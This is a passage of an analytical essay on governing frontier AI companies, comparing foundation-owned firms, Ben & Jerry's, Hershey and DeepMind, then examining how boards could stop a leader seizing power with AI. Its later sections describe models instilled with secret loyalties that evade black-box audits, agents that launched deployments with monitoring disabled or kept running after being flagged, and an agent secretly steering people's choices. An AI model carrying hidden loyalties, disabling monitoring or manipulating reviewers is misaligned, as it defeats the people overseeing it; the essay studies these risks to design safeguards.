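An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a business, or controls it through special voting shares. Typically a founder donates the shares permanently, and the foundation spends the dividends on charity or research. Economists might expect such companies to do badly, because the people who control them don't profit personally from making the managers work harder.

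Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, studied Danish companies from 1982 to 1992, and Herrmann and Franke published a study of German ones in 2002. Both studies found that foundation-owned companies performed no worse than others, and perhaps slightly better. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) examined whether these owners take a longer view. A working-paper version reported that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than companies with other owners, and that they score higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment.

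In a comparison across 28 countries, foundation-owned companies had environmental, social and governance scores 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than those of conventional companies, according to IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*. Such scores are based partly on the quality of a company's policies and reporting, and they don't measure whether it would give up a profitable product.

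Some of these advantages may have existed before the foundations did, because founders usually give away companies that are already established and profitable. For example, if half of all new companies failed within 20 years and a fifth of the survivors failed in the following 20, a company given to a foundation at age 20 would have an 80 percent chance of lasting another 20 years, compared with 50 percent for a new company. A study that ignored age would wrongly attribute this 30-point difference to foundation ownership.

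Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies of similar age, size and industry. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a project that will match foundation-owned companies around the world with family-owned and investor-owned ones. The project's funder is one of the owners under study. Matching also can't fully account for a founder's character, because someone willing to give a company away may have run it with unusual patience before doing so.

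The finding about managers may mean that foundations give executives time to carry out long projects, or that they tolerate poor executives. But foundations can intervene. Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive in 2025 after its share price had fallen steeply. Later that year, its chair and six other directors left in a dispute with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose own chair took over the company's board. The foundation's voting majority let it restrain both managers and directors, but it was worried about commercial performance, not about a danger to the public.

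Fried and Reiter think this is typical. Of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four goals, three are to support research, hospitals and other good causes, using money from the company. The fourth is to give the business a stable basis, which the foundation does mostly by keeping control. A foundation like this wants roughly what other shareholders want, over a longer period. The OpenAI Foundation may have to stop a product that would make it richer, and the record of Danish foundations is weak evidence of whether it would.

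*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws on the Danish research by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen. That work suggests that keeping the foundation's directors separate from the company's managers helps to preserve the mission, and that these companies do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners". OpenAI's overlapping boards provide little of this separation. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but their one-year terms make it doubtful, according to the chapter, that they will come to feel like owners.

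### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

The consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had used the business to support progressive causes, and Unilever agreed to share power with a board it could not choose. Fried and Reiter describe the terms and the disputes that followed. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of those disputes, so he is not entirely detached.

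Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, and the nine independent directors chose their own successors. The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority reasonably found inconsistent with the brand. It also decided how to divide the company's charitable donations. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately reported.

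For two decades, Unilever and the independent board of Ben & Jerry's settled their disputes in private. In a complaint it later filed against Unilever, the board said that it had objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever had kept the factory open. If that account is accurate, the board restrained Unilever's commercial plans.

The arrangement broke down in July 2021, when the company announced that it would end sales of its ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and not renew its Israeli partner's license. The board wanted this, but the chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The people who ran the website worked for the chief executive, so the board had to send its objection to NBC.

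At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever also lost almost $10 billion in market value very quickly. Fried and Reiter present this loss as part of the backlash, but Unilever released disappointing results around the same time, and according to the headline of an article they cite, the fall was due to rising commodity prices.

In June 2022 Unilever gave Avi Zinger, Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner, the rights to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's independent board had turned his expiring license into permanent ownership. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the overseers hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The board sued over the transfer but settled that December, so no court made a final decision on whether Unilever had broken the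 merger agreement.

A second lawsuit followed in November 2024. The independent directors accused Unilever of censoring statements about Gaza and later about President Trump, and of ousting a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the executive had resigned voluntarily.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting years already served, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead. By January, six of the eight board members had left, and the other two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in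 Magnum Feud* (2026). Under Ben & Jerry's articles, only the independent directors could have one of their own removed, but Magnum avoided this restriction by changing who was eligible to serve.

The directors challenged the changes in court, but on August 21, 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). Castel held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the Ben & Jerry's Foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and they can sue in their own right over payments that Unilever allegedly missed.

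The following week, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its charitable foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The old foundation had already said it would close by the end of the year for lack of funding, which Cohen described to Fortune (2026) as "an asset-stripping campaign dressed up as governance reform." Cohen also argues that the company added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement. ESG Dive reported that the new directors hold three of the board's five seats, and the chief executive and Michiel Kruyt hold the other two. This gives independent directors a majority again, although their predecessors did not choose them.

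The dispute has since become more personal. Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and in September Magnum accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behavior, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

Fried and Reiter see the case as a warning about overseers who overreach. They argue that the board went beyond the company's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainable farming and charity and was supposed to be nonpartisan. Overreach is a fair concern with any open-ended mission, including "benefit to humanity". But the board also lost because it was weak. It could object to decisions but did not control the staff who carried them out, the money or the bylaws, and it had no clear right to sue on the company's behalf.

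Anthropic's trust is stronger than Ben & Jerry's board in one important way, because the directors it elects can run the whole company when they hold a majority. But a bylaw change could weaken the trust too, unless the trust agreement prevents it. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, Ben & Jerry's directors also had no public official backing their powers.

### The attorney general who stopped Hershey's sale

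Such an official has been involved at the chocolate maker Hershey, though not to protect the company from its investors. Milton Hershey left control of the company to a charitable trust that supports a school for poor children. In 2002 the trust held about 77 percent of the company's votes and had more than half of its own wealth in Hershey stock. That July, news came out that the trustees were exploring a sale to diversify the trust's investments.

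People in the town of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared that a buyer would close factories. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, and a judge temporarily blocked it in early September. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion, but the trustees voted to reject the offer later that month.

The state used its authority over charities to block the sale, restraining the trustees rather than managers or outside investors. The trustees had a sensible financial reason to sell, since a collapse in Hershey's stock would have badly hurt the school. In a 2008 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. They based the estimate on share price movements, so it does not count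 what factory closures would have cost the town.

Fisher's success shows that an attorney general can stop a very large transaction within weeks. But Fisher intervened when thousands of voters could see what they stood to lose. An unsafe AI model might put many more people at risk without anyone knowing in time to complain, and most of those people could not vote for the official deciding whether to sue.

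Fried and Reiter consider Hershey, like Novo Nordisk, a poor guide to OpenAI. The trustees have a duty to raise money for the school, and the company's directors must put shareholders first. Neither group is supposed to give up profit to protect outsiders.

### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind faced a problem much closer to the one that OpenAI and Anthropic set out to solve. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the AI laboratory in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. As part of the deal, Google promised to set up an ethics board.

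The founders then spent years trying to get more independence. According to a Wall Street Journal report from May 2021, they considered a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff that the talks had failed. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

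DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. They had already sold the company, and Google owned all of it, so they needed Google's permission to limit Google's power. Google also paid for DeepMind's research, and DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019. The founders could have threatened to resign, but they would have left behind the computers, the technology and probably many of their colleagues. By contrast, Anthropic's founders created their arrangement while they still controlled the company, and OpenAI was a nonprofit before it had any investors.

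In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge. In 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to use AI for weapons. An independent DeepMind might have resisted that change, but it might not have found enough money elsewhere to stay at the frontier.

Independence from Google could also have made DeepMind's founders harder to restrain. Google can dismiss Hassabis, and an independent DeepMind would have needed someone else with that power. Separating a laboratory from its commercial parent protects it from commercial pressure, but it can weaken control over the founders if they choose their own overseers.

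### Whether missions give way to profit

In their theory of "amoral drift," Hart and Zingales attribute much of the change in companies' priorities to takeovers. They also argue that directors often mistakenly believe the law requires them to maximize share value, and so may drop a social commitment even when nobody is trying to buy the company. Public benefit status takes away this excuse, and special voting shares make takeovers harder.

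*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these remedies deal with the wrong people. It calls employees and suppliers who own large stakes in a company "superstakeholders". Employees who earn only a salary have some reason to prefer caution, since they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails. Employees who also own shares stand to gain a lot if it succeeds, and AI researchers who lose their jobs can quickly find others. OpenAI's valuation in sales of employees' shares rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year. A supplier such as Microsoft can also do far more damage by withdrawing its computers than an ordinary investor can by selling stock.

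The chapter discusses two ways to change these incentives. The first is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety targets. Somebody has to measure safety, and the chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Timing is a harder problem, because these awards usually depend on about three years of performance and a dangerous flaw could take longer to appear.

The second is to borrow from lenders who care about the mission and use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. With one proposed type of bond, the company would not have to repay the debt if it met its social goals. A company that had borrowed $1 billion this way would have to repay it if it abandoned those goals. Another type would turn into shares if the founders gave up the mission, reducing the other shareholders' stakes. The chapter concedes that few lenders would accept such terms, and $1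 billion would cover only a small part of Anthropic's bills for one year.

Other scholars are at least as skeptical. Fried and Reiter quote Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who think public-interest directors at companies like OpenAI have "largely symbolic" influence because they lack shareholders or money behind them. Gad Weiss, whom they also cite, points out that venture capitalists pay start-ups in stages and can use the next payment to press for less attention to safety.

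Fried and Reiter worry more about overseers doing too much than too little, but they doubt that OpenAI's current overseers will soon repeat the events of 2023. The company presumably chose them because they seemed unlikely to behave like their predecessors. Competitors have caught up, so holding back OpenAI alone would achieve less, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. These are reasons to expect overseers to do too little, so Fried and Reiter's near-term prediction is close to that of the scholars they criticize.

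Competition may explain more than takeovers or employees with shares do. Anthropic faced no known takeover bid or staff revolt when it dropped its promise to pause, but its rivals were going ahead. Changing how Anthropic pays its staff would not remove that pressure, because other companies would still be building similar models. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that people who think AI seriously threatens society should not leave the problem to private companies.

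### Larger sums, faster decisions and harm to outsiders

Danish foundations can be patient partly because their companies borrow little. A company that funds its growth from profits does not need investors' permission to wait. Anthropic's computing contracts are so large that even trustees with no interest in profit have to consider whether the company can pay its bills. Financial pressure defeated overseers at Ben & Jerry's, where far less money was at stake. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation received about $5 million a year and could not continue once that funding stopped.

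Decisions at AI companies also move faster than they did at Ben & Jerry's, which gave its Israeli partner almost 18 months' notice. The Ben & Jerry's board's second lawsuit has gone on for two years. Slow litigation favors whoever already controls the company's operations, which in this case was the owner.

Delay could sometimes help the overseers. Unilever took about eleven months to get around the board's decision on Israel. If a board could hold back a dangerous AI model for even half that long, engineers might have time to fix it. The board could therefore be useful even if it eventually lost the dispute, as long as it could stop the release at the start.

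The greatest difference is who a mistake would harm. Fried and Reiter count losses to investors as one half of "double trouble", which makes sense for an ice cream company. If an AI model could kill thousands of people, a board might be right to stop it even if that ruined the company. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity in a way ice cream cannot, and that they do not know whether OpenAI's protected overseers are good for society. Investors can demand a discount for the risk that overseers will go too far, but nobody compensates people outside the company for the risk that overseers will fail to act.

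## Whether a board or trust could stop a leader from seizing power with AI

A leader could start to seize power with AI without releasing a product. To stop this, a board or trust would have to learn what the leader was doing with models inside the company and act while the leader still needed other people's help.

### How AI could replace accomplices

People who seize power by force need many helpers, any of whom can refuse or raise the alarm. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought, that sufficiently capable AI would weaken this protection in three ways. A leader could replace staff, officials or soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI project could build systems that pass ordinary tests but secretly serve that person once governments and companies have adopted them.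 A small group could keep the strongest models to itself and use their skill at planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking to gain power over everyone else.

These routes can reinforce one another. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a fictional scenario in which a chief executive considers giving the company's models a secret loyalty. He lacks the technical skill to do this himself and does not dare ask his engineers, but AI already does most of the company's research, so he does not need them.

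The argument assumes that AI can do nearly all the work of the people it replaces. Exclusive access also gives a lasting advantage only if rivals do not soon build something similar, and OpenAI's competitors did. Rivals may find it harder to catch up in future. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, notes that developers themselves expect an early advantage to grow "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help build their successors.

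Davidson and colleagues want developers to write and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Most of the measures for developers would restrict the chief executive, so someone inside the company must have the power to impose them.

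### What overseers would see, and when

A board would easily notice a company replacing its staff with AI, because developers measure it. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any time, according to Pistillo and colleagues. AI led 26 percent of the company's research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. In February, the share was less than 1 percent.

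The board could limit the handover of jobs to AI through budgets and company policy, but it would be hard to know when to object because each step saves time and looks like ordinary efficiency. The directors would have to decide in advance which jobs must stay with people, such as controlling access to the models. Pistillo and colleagues found it unclear which decisions developers would reserve for people no matter how capable AI becomes. Anthropic was considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but had not said which. Its trustees could recommend a list, but only the directors or managers could adopt it.

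A secret loyalty would be much harder to see. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines it as a model's undisclosed tendency, deliberately instilled, to advance the interests of a particular person or group. It can be narrow, with one trigger and one fixed action, or broad enough for the model to judge when and how to help. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, include company executives among the people it might serve.

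*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately made models of three sizes secretly loyal to someone other than their users. Auditors who could test only the models' behavior rarely detected the loyalty, and still did poorly when they knew whom it served. Checks of the training data reliably identified the tampered samples. A board that received only the usual test results could therefore approve a secretly loyal model in good faith. If the board did learn the truth, it would probably be from an engineer who had seen the training data.

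Favoritism in a model's answers is a weaker clue. Kwon and colleagues mention a publicly available model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Finke and Casper (2026) found in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems play down their own makers' controversies. Neither finding proves that the bias was deliberate, since a model can pick one up by accident. But a board could have outsiders test for favoritism toward the chief executive as well as the company. Anthropic's published principles already state that Claude should not privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help users.

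Private use of the strongest model would leave traces in account and computing records. Directors who received those records might notice within days, while directors who didn't might never find out. The Anthropic trustees have a right to be notified of transfers to outsiders, but not of private use, and the OpenAI committee's authority is clearest over releases.

### Taking away the models as well as the job

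Dismissing a chief executive ends that person's authority but does not by itself cut off their access to the models. Someone also has to close their accounts, stop the agents they started, secure any copies of the models, and tell the company's computing suppliers whose orders to follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that agents can keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on.

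The delay could matter a great deal. If a chief executive had 300 agents (1 percent of Anthropic's total in August) working on a private project, and the directors took 48 hours to meet and vote, the agents could work a combined 14,400 hours in that time. Even at a person's speed, that is about seven years of work for one employee.

OpenAI has stopped a misbehaving agent much faster than that. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged the agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. It still took two and a half hours to end the run, even though no manager was trying to keep it going.

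It is safer to suspend a leader's access first and decide later whether to dismiss them. A board could adopt a rule in advance that lets the head of security and one independent director suspend anyone's access, including the chief executive's, for a few days. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a similar lesson from stock exchanges, which halt trading at levels they set in calmer times so that nobody has to decide in a panic. A temporary suspension would also do less damage than a dismissal if the suspicion proved wrong.

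A model secretly loyal to a chief executive would remain so even after that person left, and it might pass the loyalty on to any later model it helped to train. Pistillo and colleagues warn of a similar "misalignment cycle", in which models with unintended goals influence the training of the models that replace them. The new management might have to go back to an older model it trusted and repeat months of work.

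### When threats to quit lose their force

In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and the board had no one to replace them. AI agents might now be able to do part of their work. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. In theory, 85 percent of those combined workdays would remain if every researcher quit.

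That figure greatly overstates what the company could do without its researchers, because it measures the amount of work, not its importance. According to Globaia's summary of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Most of the gain came from AI that helped researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

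Automation may even give employees more leverage for a while. Anthropic has found that its agents spend about 80 percent of their working sessions waiting for human input. If the few people who answer the agents' questions left together, a lot of automated work would stop too. This would change once AI could build its successors without human help, which developers expect in 2027 or 2028, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

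If AI agents could do the staff's work, a board could dismiss a popular chief executive without fearing that the company would collapse, but a chief executive could also ignore engineers who refused an improper order. The chief executive would probably benefit more, because chief executives direct the agents every day, while part-time directors would need someone to run the company for them. Both sides would depend more on suppliers of computing power, since agents cannot work without it.

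Overseers would also lose their best source of warnings if AI agents replaced employees, because agents working for the chief executive might not speak up about a power grab. The directors who dismissed Altman relied on evidence from two of his senior colleagues. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing, stayed but said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Neither accused anyone of a power grab, but people like them might speak up about one.

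Fewer employees could also weaken the trust's legal protection. If the co-founders need employees' votes to override the trust, as the prospectus seems to provide, 50 employees whom they had chosen to keep would be a much smaller obstacle than a workforce of thousands. Anthropic could reduce this risk by requiring a minimum number of independent voters, or by letting dismissed employees keep their votes for some time.

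### Models that never leave the company

Halting releases will do little to restrain a leader if developers stop releasing their best models anyway. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reported that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some people in these debates wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

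Keeping a model inside the company may be sensible if outsiders could use it for cyberattacks, but it also creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. The two jobs of a dual safeguard can conflict here, because a careful safety committee could make a power grab easier by halting a release while the company's leaders went on using the model.

According to Mills, some insiders favor keeping the most capable models inside the company while selling products for science, business and other fields. The company could then make money from a model without releasing it. Commercial pressure can lead to unsafe releases, but releases also let outsiders find out what a company has built. If that pressure weakened, a board or trust would have to learn about new models in some other way.

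Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, but that doesn't settle what its leaders may do with models they don't release. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed unreleased models more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company considered itself responsible for how it used models as well as for what it released.

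The simplest remedy is to require overseers to approve a model's internal use before it starts, with separate limits on who may use the model and for what. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy that included part of such a procedure. If the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided to deploy a model, they were to tell the board and the trust before going ahead. The trustees also received reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. They could have learned from this that a dangerous model existed, but not what a particular executive was doing with it, and the procedure gave them no veto.

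Sharing the model with several outside parties would reduce the leaders' advantage, but it would create more places from which someone could steal or misuse it. Giving a few vetted evaluators and public agencies supervised access is probably the better compromise. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that governments' lack of insight into internal models lets a small group act quickly and in secret. Even without access to the models, officials could prepare better if they knew what those models could do.

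### When a government wants the power

A board or trust can do much less about a government. Davidson and colleagues warn that political leaders could replace officials and soldiers with obedient AI, which they might well buy from a frontier developer. The board could refuse a voluntary contract, or insist that the models keep their rules against helping anyone seize power, but it could not simply refuse a valid legal order. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to give priority to defense contracts, although it is unclear how far that power extends to a developer's safety rules.

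Two bills that Pistillo and colleagues discuss, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give new emergency powers to the secretaries of commerce and homeland security. Officials might be able to use these powers to stop a rogue chief executive faster than a board could. But a secretary who wanted a developer's help with something improper could also threaten to use them against a company that refused.

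If a chief executive and senior officials misused a model together, they could classify the project as secret. Most directors, shareholders and state attorneys general would then be unable to see it, and federal authorities would have little reason to investigate. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that secrecy should cover the contents of a decision record but never its existence. Directors would at least know that the company had made a decision whose record they could not read. They could refuse to let the work continue until an independent director with the right clearance had read it.

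A refusal would be more effective if the government could not take over the model and no other developer accepted the contract. Buying from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues propose, would limit the damage from one company's secretly loyal model, but it would not stop a political leader who had found several willing sellers. Preventing a seizure of power would still depend mostly on courts, legislatures and officials who refuse unlawful orders.

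### Approvals, records and audits

Requiring several people to approve sensitive uses would deal with exclusive access most directly. The requirement could cover running a model without monitoring or its usual refusals, changing the data that shapes whose interests the model serves, and giving one person's project a large share of the computing power. OpenAI already lists approval by several people as a protection for its model weights, but a leader could misuse a model without copying the weights.

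One refusal should be enough to stop a request, and the approvers have to be independent of one another and of the chief executive. If three approvers would each let an improper request through 20 percent of the time, and they judged it independently, all three would approve it only 0.8 percent of the time. If they always made the same decision because they followed the chief executive's lead, the figure would stay at 20 percent. The chief executive should therefore be unable to dismiss or promote at least one of them.

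People may also approve whatever an AI system recommends. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, participants whose AI agent had secret instructions to favor one option chose that option 86 percent of the time. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by planting flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. American airport security already runs a similar test by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. A board could order such a test without waiting for a new law, and it would learn much more from the results than from a written assurance that people were in charge.

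Board access to records of internal use would help with all three routes, but there are far too many records for directors to read. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts of agents' work a week. Automated monitors flag about 100,000, and people read about 50 of those. Directors would need a much shorter list covering every use of a model without safeguards, every large private computing budget, and every decision to turn off monitoring.

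The list would be useless if the chief executive could edit it. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends tamper-proof logs, strict access controls and programs to detect insider threats. Such programs usually look for disloyal employees, so a board would have to make sure they also covered senior executives. The board should also receive an alert when records stop arriving. OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and a leader who controlled the same systems could do so deliberately.

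Outside audits could check whether the logs were complete and look for secret loyalties in the training data. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for METR's 2026 study but kept the right to remove confidential information from the published version. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on evidence missing from the published version. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic used for safety was dropped midway through the study.

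An auditor who reported to the board would not have the same problem, because directors can read trade secrets that competitors should not see. The independent directors should choose and pay the auditor, and managers should have no right to remove anything from the report or narrow its scope. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. This would be a considerable improvement, especially if the evaluators could also examine how executives used the models and report their findings directly to the trustees.

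Of these additions, the approval rule could stop a power grab soonest, but only if the company's software enforced it. Records and audits would take longer to help, and a careful leader could still evade them. However, they would make ignoring the rule riskier, because the leader would have to deceive the auditors as well as the approvers.

### Overseers who could be captured

A body that controlled access to the strongest models would itself be worth capturing. A chief executive could fill it with allies, officials could pressure its members, or the members could decide to use the models themselves. Anthropic's trust has often had only three members, so an outsider who won over two of them might control its choice of directors.

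The damage captured overseers could do depends on their powers. If they could only inspect and refuse, they could obstruct useful work or fail to stop a leader, but they could not give the models orders. They might still help an ally by approving that person's requests and refusing everyone else's, and their approval could make other people less suspicious. Captured overseers who can choose directors are more dangerous, because they can put an ally in charge of the whole company.

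Dividing these powers would therefore be safer. The trust or foundation could choose directors, a separate group could approve sensitive uses, and auditors could report to both. A leader would then have to win over several groups. Decisions would also take longer, which could be serious if the company needed its strongest model within minutes to stop a cyberattack. An emergency exception could allow this use if the exception expired within hours and using it immediately alerted the auditors.

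An override at Anthropic could end the power of captured trustees, or of honest trustees who had challenged a leader. Honest trustees would have some protection if the override took effect only after 30 days and the leader's access to the strongest models were suspended in the meantime. Honest co-founders who used the override would have to wait a month, but the trustees would have time to show employees their evidence.
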